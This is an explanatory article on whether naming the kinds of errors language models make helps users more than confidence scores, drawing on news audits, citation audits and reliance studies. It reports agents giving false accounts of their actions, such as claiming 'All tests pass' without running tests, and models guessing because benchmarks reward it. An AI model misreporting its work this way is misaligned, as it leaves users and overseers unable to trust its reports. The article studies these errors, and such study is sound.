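# Telling users which kinds of errors an AI model makes, compared with showing how confident it is

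## What users can be told about errors, and how reliance is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text in reply to a question or an instruction. Their answers are often right, but the wrong ones rarely look any different. Companies have mostly dealt with this by showing users either a general notice that the system can make mistakes or some signal of how confident it is. They could instead name the kinds of mistake the system makes, such as citing works that do not exist, merging two people into one or giving outdated facts, so that users know what to check. It is not yet clear whether this would help users more than a confidence score. Nobody appears to have compared the two in an experiment on a language model's answers, so the evidence has to come from audits, surveys, theory and experiments on related problems.

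### Five messages about one answer

In May 2025, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. Both the title and the year were wrong. The other two models gave different wrong titles and wrongly placed the work at Harvard and MIT (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). A product could have shown any of five messages beside GPT-4o's answer.

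| Message | What it gives the reader | Possible wording here |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | The share of all outputs that are right | "44% of this model's references are correct in every detail" |
| Confidence score | How likely this particular answer is to be right | "90% sure" |
| Error region | A class of inputs on which the system fails more often than usual | "References on little-studied subjects are wrong more often" |
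| Error type | The form a mistake takes | "May give titles of works that do not exist" |
| Error cause | The reason the system fails | "The training text hardly mentions this dissertation" |

The 44% comes from a real count, though on another subject. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on three mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. They found that 77 (44%) were correct in every detail, 64 belonged to real works but contained an error, and 35 matched no work at all. The accuracy figure is a good reason to check references, but it applies equally to all of them and doesn't show what checking would involve.

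The same count also yields an error region. GPT-4o invented 4 of its 68 references on depression (6%), but 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%) and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), about which researchers have published less. A user who knows this can concentrate on checking references for the less-studied disorders. Knowing the error types also helps the user choose how to check. Searching for the title exposes an invented reference, and following the link exposes a wrong identifier on a real paper. A working link does not show that the reference is real, because 21 of the 33 identifiers attached to invented references led to real but unrelated articles. Linardon and colleagues suggest that the model invented more references on the less-studied disorders because its training text contains less about them. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a user told only this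 explanation would still have to work out which references to distrust.

A single accuracy figure can also hide differences between models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real, traceable paper about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But for those papers, Opus listed the authors correctly 78.7% of the time and Sonnet only 28.7%. The wrong lists typically had a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Not all current models invent references at GPT-4o's rate, either. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the best models invented 0.2% of the statute sections they cited from memory. Anyone writing a notice that names error types would have to keep it up to date with such differences.

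Unlike the other four messages, a confidence score applies to one particular answer. Its value depends partly on calibration, which means that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. But a system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help users choose which answers to check. The confidence that models state in their own answers can similarly differ little between right and wrong ones. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a test on Saudi and European data protection law, invented citations carried an average stated confidence of 0.91, against 0.95 for correct responses. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also reports that a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

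The legal test also shows what other messages might have added. Of the 90 invented citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law, so the error region was sharply defined. On the answerable questions about that law, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one, and the most common error was to cite an adjacent article. A user who knew this would know which citations to check and where to start looking for the right article. An audit of the model's output cannot show whether users would do so.

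The five messages are worth keeping apart because studies that test one are often cited as evidence for another. An experiment in which people learn that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) does badly on short reviews tests an error region. Applying its result to a notice about invented citations relies on an analogy, which may be a good one. The boundaries are not always sharp. "Requests for references" is a class of inputs and "invented reference" is a form of mistake, and a sensible notice might well give both. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, make a related distinction between information on what a system does and information on how it works. Of the five messages, only the error cause describes how the system works.

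### Why a false sentence reads as well as a true one

Developers train a language model on a large collection of text, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to similar text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selects one, usually among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It doesn't look up facts unless the product adds a search tool. The model learns best what recurs in its training text, such as spelling, grammar and the typical wording of machine learning dissertation titles. The title of one particular dissertation hardly recurs, so when asked for it, the model fills in words that fit the pattern. The result is as fluent as a true title because the same learned patterns produce both. Because the model selects tokens partly by chance, the invented answer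 can also change between attempts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also explain the cause mathematically. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. That task is easy for spelling, which has patterns a model can learn, but hard for birthdays, which have none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if every sentence it learned from was true. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing raises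 a model's expected score. This explains why models invent titles, but it does not help a reader tell which titles are invented.

### Reliance and its measures

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out that such definitions treat an output as wholly right or wrong, whereas a page of generated text may contain nineteen sound statements and one invented reference. It therefore makes more sense to measure reliance on long answers by counting individual claims than by counting whole answers.

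Hindsight can also distort how reliance is judged. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is surely sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge the user's strategy by what the user could expect, not by the outcome. That is reasonable when the user cannot check the answer. But a reader can usually look up a citation in a minute or two, so the outcome seems the better measure there.

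Measuring reliance takes more than counting how often users agree with the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of users' final decisions and 8 reported the share of decisions in which users agreed with the AI. Both figures can rise simply because people follow a good system more often. Ten of the experiments used a stricter method, in which the user answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and may change the answer. The researchers count how often users who were initially wrong adopted correct advice, and how often users who were initially right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. They exclude cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI.

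### Discrimination and caution

People who see a warning may accept fewer wrong answers because they have become better at telling which answers are wrong (discrimination) or because they accept fewer answers overall (caution). More caution by itself reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, to people who take advice from an AI. The measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d prime"):

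d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, 84% has a z of about 1, and 16% has a z of about −1. The model behind d′ assumes that each answer seems more or less trustworthy to the user, that right answers seem somewhat more trustworthy on average, and that the user accepts every answer above some cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers the shares of both right and wrong answers accepted but doesn't change d′, which rises only when the gap in how trustworthy right and wrong answers seem gets wider. If d′ is 0, the user accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

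Suppose a user sees 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without any notice, the user accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. The table also shows what happens after each of two notices.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 0.80 | 80 |
| Notice A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.84 | 74 |
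| Notice B | 74 of 80 (92.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 1.96 | 88 |

Almost all of the change after notice A is added caution. The user accepts 10 wrong answers instead of 16, which looks like a success on its own, but also rejects 12 more right answers, and d′ barely changes. After notice B, the user accepts only 6 wrong answers and rejects only 2 more right ones than before the notice, and d′ more than doubles. Berger and colleagues measure caution with c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values and rises as people accept less. It goes from −1.24 to −0.42 after notice A and to −0.46 after notice B. Both notices therefore make the user more cautious by a similar amount, and they differ mainly in how much they improve discrimination.

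Simpler measures can overstate how much better a user has become at spotting errors. After notice A, the user is hardly any better, but the difference between the two acceptance rates doubles from 15 to 30 percentage points. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, instead divide the rate at which people adopt helpful advice by the rate at which they adopt unhelpful advice. On the numbers above, a ratio of this kind also rises after notice A, from 1.2 to 1.6. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on language-model advice and found that they reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

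Caution can still be worthwhile if a wrong citation may end up in a court filing. Turning away twelve right answers to stop six wrong ones can then be justified, especially if "turning away" an answer only means looking it up. But users may need less caution when the AI is much better than they are. Berger and colleagues re-analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, mostly on classifiers, and found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. The formula gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 for these averages, so people were both reluctant to take advice and poor at telling right advice from wrong.

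The test for each experiment below is therefore whether d′ rose, where the data allow. Calculating d′ requires the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and enough cases of each. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions on skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. When physicians judged that at least one source supported the model's answer, those who had been wrong adopted correct advice in 93 of 121 cases, and those who had been right adopted incorrect advice in 15 of 23. When they saw no such support, the figures were 17 of 50 and 2 of 25. This gives a d′ of about 0.3 with apparent support and 1.0 without it. Physicians accepted advice much more readily when sources seemed to support it, but were no better at telling correct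 advice from incorrect.

The second of these values is fragile, however. It would have been 0.8 if one more of the 25 physicians had given way, and 1.3 if one fewer had. The physicians also judged the support themselves rather than having it assigned at random, so the comparison cannot show that the sources caused the difference. When people accept all or none of the answers in a group, z has no finite value and the analyst has to apply a correction, which can determine the result in a small study.

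A quiz on what people know about AI errors would be easier to run, but it wouldn't measure whether they catch those errors. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which is about designing tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) also treat checking as a signal detection task. They point out that a person may know that models make things up and still miss a made-up claim under time pressure.

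## Audits and benchmarks: which kinds of error language models make

Before a developer can write a notice naming the types of errors a product makes, someone has to find out what they are and how often they occur. Both depend on the whole product, not just the model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes information in the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from information in its context (the text it receives during one conversation) and in stores outside the model. An invented reference typically comes from the weights. A product that searches the web can also make errors because the model misreports a page or the page is out of date.

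### Six error types and how to catch them

Many of the recorded examples of language model errors come from news audits. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into 38 "failure modes". The table below uses six broader types, with examples from both publications and from the British consumer group Which?. None of these three sources gives times for the checks, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

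| Error type | Recorded example | Check | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on EU enlargement goals for 2040 that does not exist | Search for the source by title | A minute if the source exists, longer to be sure that it doesn't |
| Misattribution | Gemini wrote that US tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items" and cited a White House page that gives no such list | Open the source and find the passage | A few minutes per claim |
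| Blended entity | ChatGPT treated the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Mexico as one | Look up several identifying details separately | A few minutes, if the user suspects anything |
| Stale fact | ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, a month after his death | Look for a recent source | Under a minute |
| Unsupported inference | ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Schengen states, which holds only for travellers who need a visa | Read the rule and its exceptions | Up to an hour, or an expert's help |
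| False report of an action | Perplexity and ChatGPT reported that they had found or could open nothing by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, then listed links to NRK | Compare the report with the log or the result | Seconds with a log, otherwise the user repeats the work |

**Fabrication.** When a model writes a reference from its weights, it chooses each part only to fit the parts before it, so it can combine pieces of real works into a reference to a work that doesn't exist. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) calls such references chimeric and found nine in 50 survey papers on language models. One gives the correct identifier for a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A user who only follows the link will find a real paper on the right subject and may not notice the error, so the user also has to compare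 the authors and the title.

A bad link is poor evidence that a reference is fabricated. İlter found 41 real works with a faulty identifier and only 13 fabricated references. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a study of 931 papers in which the DOI, the standard identifier for articles, was consistently the least accurate part of a reference. Proving that a work does not exist also takes longer than finding one that does. Automatic lookups confirmed 93% of the 9,281 references in İlter's sample, but 326 needed a second search and an individual judgment, about 25 for every fabricated reference found. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counts a reference as fabricated only after repeated manual searches have failed and some of its details have proved false.

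**Misattribution.** AI search products commonly turn the user's question into a search query, copy passages from the results into the model's context and have the model write an answer with links. The model generates the links the same way it generates the words, so it can put a link beside a claim that the linked page does not contain. The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports and got a detailed answer with many figures that appeared in neither of the cited sources. SRF's journalist found the figures nearly impossible to verify. Quotations are easier to check because the user can search the page for the exact words. Perplexity attributed the words "drastic pay reductions" to a British union leader, but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts".

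**Blended entities.** When two people or companies share a name and appear in similar sentences, a model can attribute facts about one to the other. It can also do this when a search returns pages about both. Each detail may be true of one of them, so checking a single detail can falsely reassure the user. The evidence on how often this happens is weak. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) is a press release for a service that the company sells to businesses worried about this error.

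**Stale facts.** A model's weights do not change after training, so without search it describes the world as its training text did. With search, it can still repeat outdated information from the pages it finds. Copilot said NATO had 30 members, accurately citing a 2023 article, but Sweden's accession in 2024 had brought the number to 32. It also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford based on a BBC article from 2006, an error that readers could have caught by checking the article's date.

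**Unsupported inference.** An answer may claim more than its source supports. ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. The facts used in such an answer can all be correct. Users can notice a missing exception only if they know or suspect that there is one, so this type of error is the hardest to turn into a useful instruction.

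**False reports of actions.** An agent is a model that can act, for instance by searching, editing files or sending email. The product runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the context. Nothing forces the agent's closing message to match the record of those commands. Messages about programming jobs very often end with "All tests pass", whether or not anyone ran the tests. The nearest thing to a count of false reports is the EBU study's figure for claims about sources. In 54% of Gemini's answers, evaluators noted phrases such as "according to RTVE" with no link or with a link to a different outlet. None of the other assistants exceeded 4%. The study covered answers to news questions, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport longer jobs.

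### Why training leaves models guessing

The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies best to fabrication. Its full bound, which ties false output to errors on the easier task of judging validity, is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, V is the set of valid statements and E is the set of plausible false ones. The term err_iiv is the error rate on the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid, using a rule that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random, so each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The factor of two arises because the rule accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its share of the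 test. The last two terms account for valid statements that the rule wrongly rejects. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and the usual training method keeps it small.

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is only about half a percent. If the model had no way of learning the date, the rule can do little better than chance at telling valid responses from false ones, and its error rate, err_iiv, is near one half. The bound then puts the model's error rate close to 100%. For a well-documented birthday such as Einstein's, err_iiv is small and the model seldom gets the date wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies that likewise found more fabrication about concepts that are rarer in the training text. Its own tests found that models respond to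 nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare ones.

Rare facts are only one cause of errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. Rare facts also do not explain why Gemini misreported the White House page it was citing.

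Many benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points from answering, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second incentive. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

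A comparison on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows how much a model's willingness to guess affects its error rate. According to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI research, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

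### Counts from news audits

The EBU study covers 2,709 answers that the assistants gave to 30 questions in 14 languages in late May and early June 2025. The journalists rated 45% of the answers as having at least one significant issue. Problems with sourcing affected 31%, inaccuracy 20%, missing context 14% and confusion of opinion with fact 6%. These figures add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several problems, so they are not an error profile in the strict sense (the share of all mistakes that falls under each type). The categories are also too broad for most notices. "Sourcing" covers invented links, answers with no links, and real links that don't support the claim, and a user would check for each of these differently.

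The journalists were often judging how an assistant had used their own organisation's reporting, and the EBU is pressing AI companies to treat that reporting better. This may have made the journalists strict about attribution. But they also knew the stories and could spot subtle distortions that an outside rater would miss.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* repeated these figures in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants had produced the answers. Newer tests are smaller or measure something else. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and rated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated information and presented rules from one part of the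 UK as applying everywhere. Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026) reports that six chatbots were more likely than four search engines to challenge the false premises of 30 questions based on propaganda. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

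None of these tests repeats the EBU's method, so they cannot establish a trend. But they suggest that a notice about invented facts alone would leave out many of the errors now found in answers about news and public affairs. The notice would also need to cover outdated facts and rules stated too broadly.

### Invented references in published papers

Researchers have counted invented references in published work on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real references always fail to match, so the study used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. A letter to *The Lancet* from a team led by Maxim Topaz covers biomedical papers, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical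 papers* summarises its method. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses invented references from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined two years of papers from three language technology conferences.

| Audit | Sample | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references, 2020 to August 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the archive, in August 2025 |
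| *Lancet* letter, from CIDRAP | 97.1 million references, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046, or 1 in 24,000 |
| İlter | 9,012 references in 50 survey papers | 13, or 0.14% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 100, in 53 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | All ACL, NAACL and EMNLP papers, 2024 and 2025 | At least one in nearly 300 papers |

The first two audits both cover PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, but their rates of fake references there differ widely. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27%, or about 1 reference in 370, by August 2025. Part of the gap comes from the dates, since the *Lancet* figure averages over the early months, when fakes were rare. Another likely reason, raised in Practical Neurology, is that the *Lancet* team left out references without a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier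 of its own, so this probably excluded many fakes. The team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were fake, but not how many fakes it missed.

Audits can also overstate errors. İlter first reported in January 2026 that 17% of the references in the survey papers appeared not to exist. When İlter checked the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, the rate fell to 0.14%. The extraction software had damaged identifiers and missed the reference lists of 16 papers, and none of the suspect references that İlter could trace was fabricated.

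The rise over time is easier to trust than any single rate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the *Lancet* team's finding that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in their four archives for 2025.

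These findings don't provide an error profile for any particular model. The audits count invented references that authors failed to remove, without identifying which model wrote them, and the *Lancet* team could not rule out deliberate fraud. Rates are far higher in experiments where researchers ask models for references, ranging from 19.9% to 91.4% in the studies from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite. To build an error profile, a developer would need to run such experiments on its own current model.

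The audits show that people rarely make even the simplest check. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. Each NeurIPS paper had passed three to five reviewers. Checking a sample of the references would often have missed the invented ones. In all four archives, the number of papers with a small share of unmatched references grew much faster than the number with at least half unmatched. If one reference in a list of forty is invented, a reader who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. In İlter's much smaller sample, though, two papers contained 11 of the 13 fakes, so finding one fake is a good reason to check the rest of that paper's references.

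### What web search changes

If search led models to attribute claims to the wrong real sources instead of inventing sources, a product with search could tell users to read the cited source rather than check that it exists. The EBU figures partly fit this idea. The assistants usually gave links, sourcing was the most common problem, and one frequent fault was citing a real page that did not contain the claim. But the study did not test the same assistants with search switched off, so it can't show that search changed the kind of error they made.

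Fabrication also persisted. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced credible-looking links to pages that do not exist. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy, and some of the quotations appear to be invented. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in papers began to rise most steeply in mid-2024. They suggest that AI search and research assistants may be part of the reason, which would mean that these tools add to the problem instead of curing it. They did not test this, and growing use of AI could explain the timing equally well.

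Search also affects how often an assistant declines to answer. The EBU study cites figures from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, showing that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live search. Questions that once got no answer can now get a wrong one. On balance, search seems to require users to check for misattribution and old pages as well as fabrication. A notice for a product with search would need to cover both sources that may not exist and sources that may not support the claim.

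### Is an error profile stable enough to publish?

The BBC asked the same four assistants questions about the news in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, but the mix of issues also changed.

| Share of answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: accuracy | 46% | 25% |
| Gemini: sourcing | about 47% | 47% |
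| Gemini: context | 36% | 5% |
| Copilot: sourcing | 27% | 10% |
| Copilot: context | about 24% | 24% |

A notice written in December 2024 would have warned equally about Gemini's accuracy and sourcing, and nearly as much about missing context. Six months later, sourcing was by far Gemini's most common problem. For Copilot, missing context had become more common than sourcing problems. With roughly 90 answers per assistant in the first round and 60 in the second, chance alone could move a figure by about ten points, but the large drops in error rates exceed that. Better models may not explain all of these drops, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

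The error profile also varies within one version of a model. Across all 22 broadcasters, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 47% at the BBC. The broadcasters began each question by asking the model to use their material, and the EBU study suggests that this wording may have prompted Gemini to claim sources it did not link to. Users who ask without such a request might see a different mix of errors. The profile also varies by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. In the test on Saudi and European law described earlier, nearly all the invented citations concerned Saudi law.

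The same question can get different answers on different days, as the title of Full Fact's report indicates. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London also found models highly inconsistent when it tested them on questions about British public services. A single run of an audit therefore gives a noisy estimate, and a developer should repeat each question before publishing a percentage.

Some error patterns vary less between assistants. In the EBU study, between 18% and 22% of each assistant's answers contained significant inaccuracies, and all four assistants made basic factual errors. Fast-moving stories led to errors across assistants and languages, as obscure facts do in the tests of fabrication. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a list of error types, with the subjects in which each is most common, and expect it to stay accurate for some months. Any percentages would need a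 date, a model version and a description of the questions, and the developer would have to measure them again after each major update.

### Can a model report its own error types?

Asking a model which kinds of errors it makes would take much less work than an audit. None of these audits compared a model's prediction of its own error profile with a count of its errors, so there is no direct evidence of how accurate such predictions are. Some evidence from single answers is discouraging. In an answer to the American broadcaster NPR, Gemini wrote that it was "drawing from NPR sources", but none of its 11 links led to NPR. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini answered that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same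 answer. Each answer could have flagged the problem but instead made it worse or left it uncorrected.

Research that Kalai and colleagues cite has found that the numbers inside a model carry some information about whether its answer is accurate. That information could improve a confidence score, but it doesn't show whether a doubtful reference is invented, out of date or attached to the wrong claim. A model can also state that language models invent citations, because its training text contains many articles about this. Those articles describe older models, so a self-description based on them could overstate fabrication and leave out errors the current version makes.

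Models may be more useful for sorting errors when they are given the evidence. İlter used Claude to prepare verdicts on the 326 doubtful references from search records and publishers' pages, and then reviewed the verdicts. The paper does not report how often Claude's first verdict was right. To test a model's self-knowledge properly, researchers could simply ask it to predict what share of its mistakes on a set of questions will fall under each type, have people classify the mistakes it then makes, and compare the two.

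## Surveys and prediction tasks: which errors people expect from a computer

A notice that names error types helps most when users do not already expect those errors. One argument for such notices is that many people think AI works like a calculator. They expect a computer to look up or compute exact answers, and to fail only if it breaks down, is misused or lacks data. A user who thinks this might check whether an answer is out of date, but would have no reason to wonder whether a cited court case exists. Surveys partly support this argument, although most measure how much people trust machines rather than which mistakes they expect.

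### The perfect automation schema and the machine heuristic

Before chatbots became common, psychologists had described people with a "perfect automation schema", who expect automated systems to perform almost perfectly and do not forgive them when they fail. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for this schema, with one scale for high expectations and another for all-or-none thinking, the tendency to see a system as either working perfectly or broken. Researchers had already proposed that people with a stronger schema lose more trust after an error, and experiments with automated aids can test this directly.

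The evidence for the schema is mixed. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, wrote a new questionnaire because answers to related items in the old one were not consistent enough. In three other studies, one of them with F-16 pilots whose aircraft had an automatic system for avoiding the ground, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, but all-or-none thinking made no difference. This is a difficulty for the theory because, according to an earlier argument that Gibson and colleagues cite, all-or-none thinking is the better measure of the schema, while high expectations are closer to a general readiness to trust machines. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, also note that recent findings contradict the older evidence.

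The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that an answer must be exact and unbiased because it comes from a machine. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements of this kind. It predicts that people will trust machines more on tasks that seem to need precision than on tasks that need judgement. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) reports from earlier research that people often expect machines to be predictable, follow programmed rules and give exact responses. A 68-year-old American quoted in Fortune (2024) made the same distinction between precision and judgement for chatbots, saying "Grammar and words, that's something that's concrete," but that political judgement was not.

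Neither idea is specific enough to determine what a notice should contain. Two people can have equally high expectations of machines, one because they think chatbots retrieve verified facts and the other because their thermostat has never failed. Only the first has a belief about how chatbots work that would lead them to overlook an invented reference.

### What Americans think happens when they ask a question

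The most direct evidence comes from an August 2025 poll in which the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. The institute's own analysis concentrated on attitudes to AI, but it published the full data, and the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed them further. The table gives the four answers. Its last two columns are inferences from each belief, because the pollsters did not ask which errors people expected.

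| What people think the tool does | Share | Errors this predicts | Errors this hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Missing or outdated entries | Fabrication, blended entities, different answers to the same question |
| Guesses which words come next, from learned patterns | 28% | Fabrication, blended entities | Misreadings of real web pages, if the user assumes that it never consults any |
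| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Outdated replies, stock replies that miss the point | Fabrication, false reports of actions |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% | Slips and gaps in knowledge | Invented references, unless the person is lying |

The 28% who chose the second answer were right about the model itself. The 45% who chose the database were expecting stale facts, an error chatbots do make. They had less reason to expect fabrication, because a database has no entry for a work that does not exist. To them, a full reference with authors, a year and a page number would look like proof that the system had found a record.

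The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not answer "not sure", so some probably guessed. Random guessing cannot explain the result, because only 6% chose the human writer, and guesses spread evenly across the four answers could therefore have added at most 6 points to each. A more serious worry is that some people had never thought about the question and picked whatever sounded most like a computer. The database answer was also partly right. ChatGPT could already search the web by then, and a user who had seen it list its sources might reasonably describe that as looking something up.

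Experience with chatbots made almost no difference. Among regular users, 27% chose the correct answer and 44% chose the database. This is unsurprising because a system's correct output looks the same whether the system retrieved it or generated it.

However, people who believe that a chatbot looks up its answers can still know that it makes things up. In the poll, 51% knew that an AI "hallucinating" means making things up, but only 28% had chosen the right account of how the tool works. At least 23% of respondents therefore knew about hallucination but held one of the other three beliefs. Some of them may have guessed the meaning of the word, and others may have learned that chatbots make things up without changing their idea of how chatbots work. Lin notes that the same person, even a researcher, can hold both informal and technical accounts of a system.

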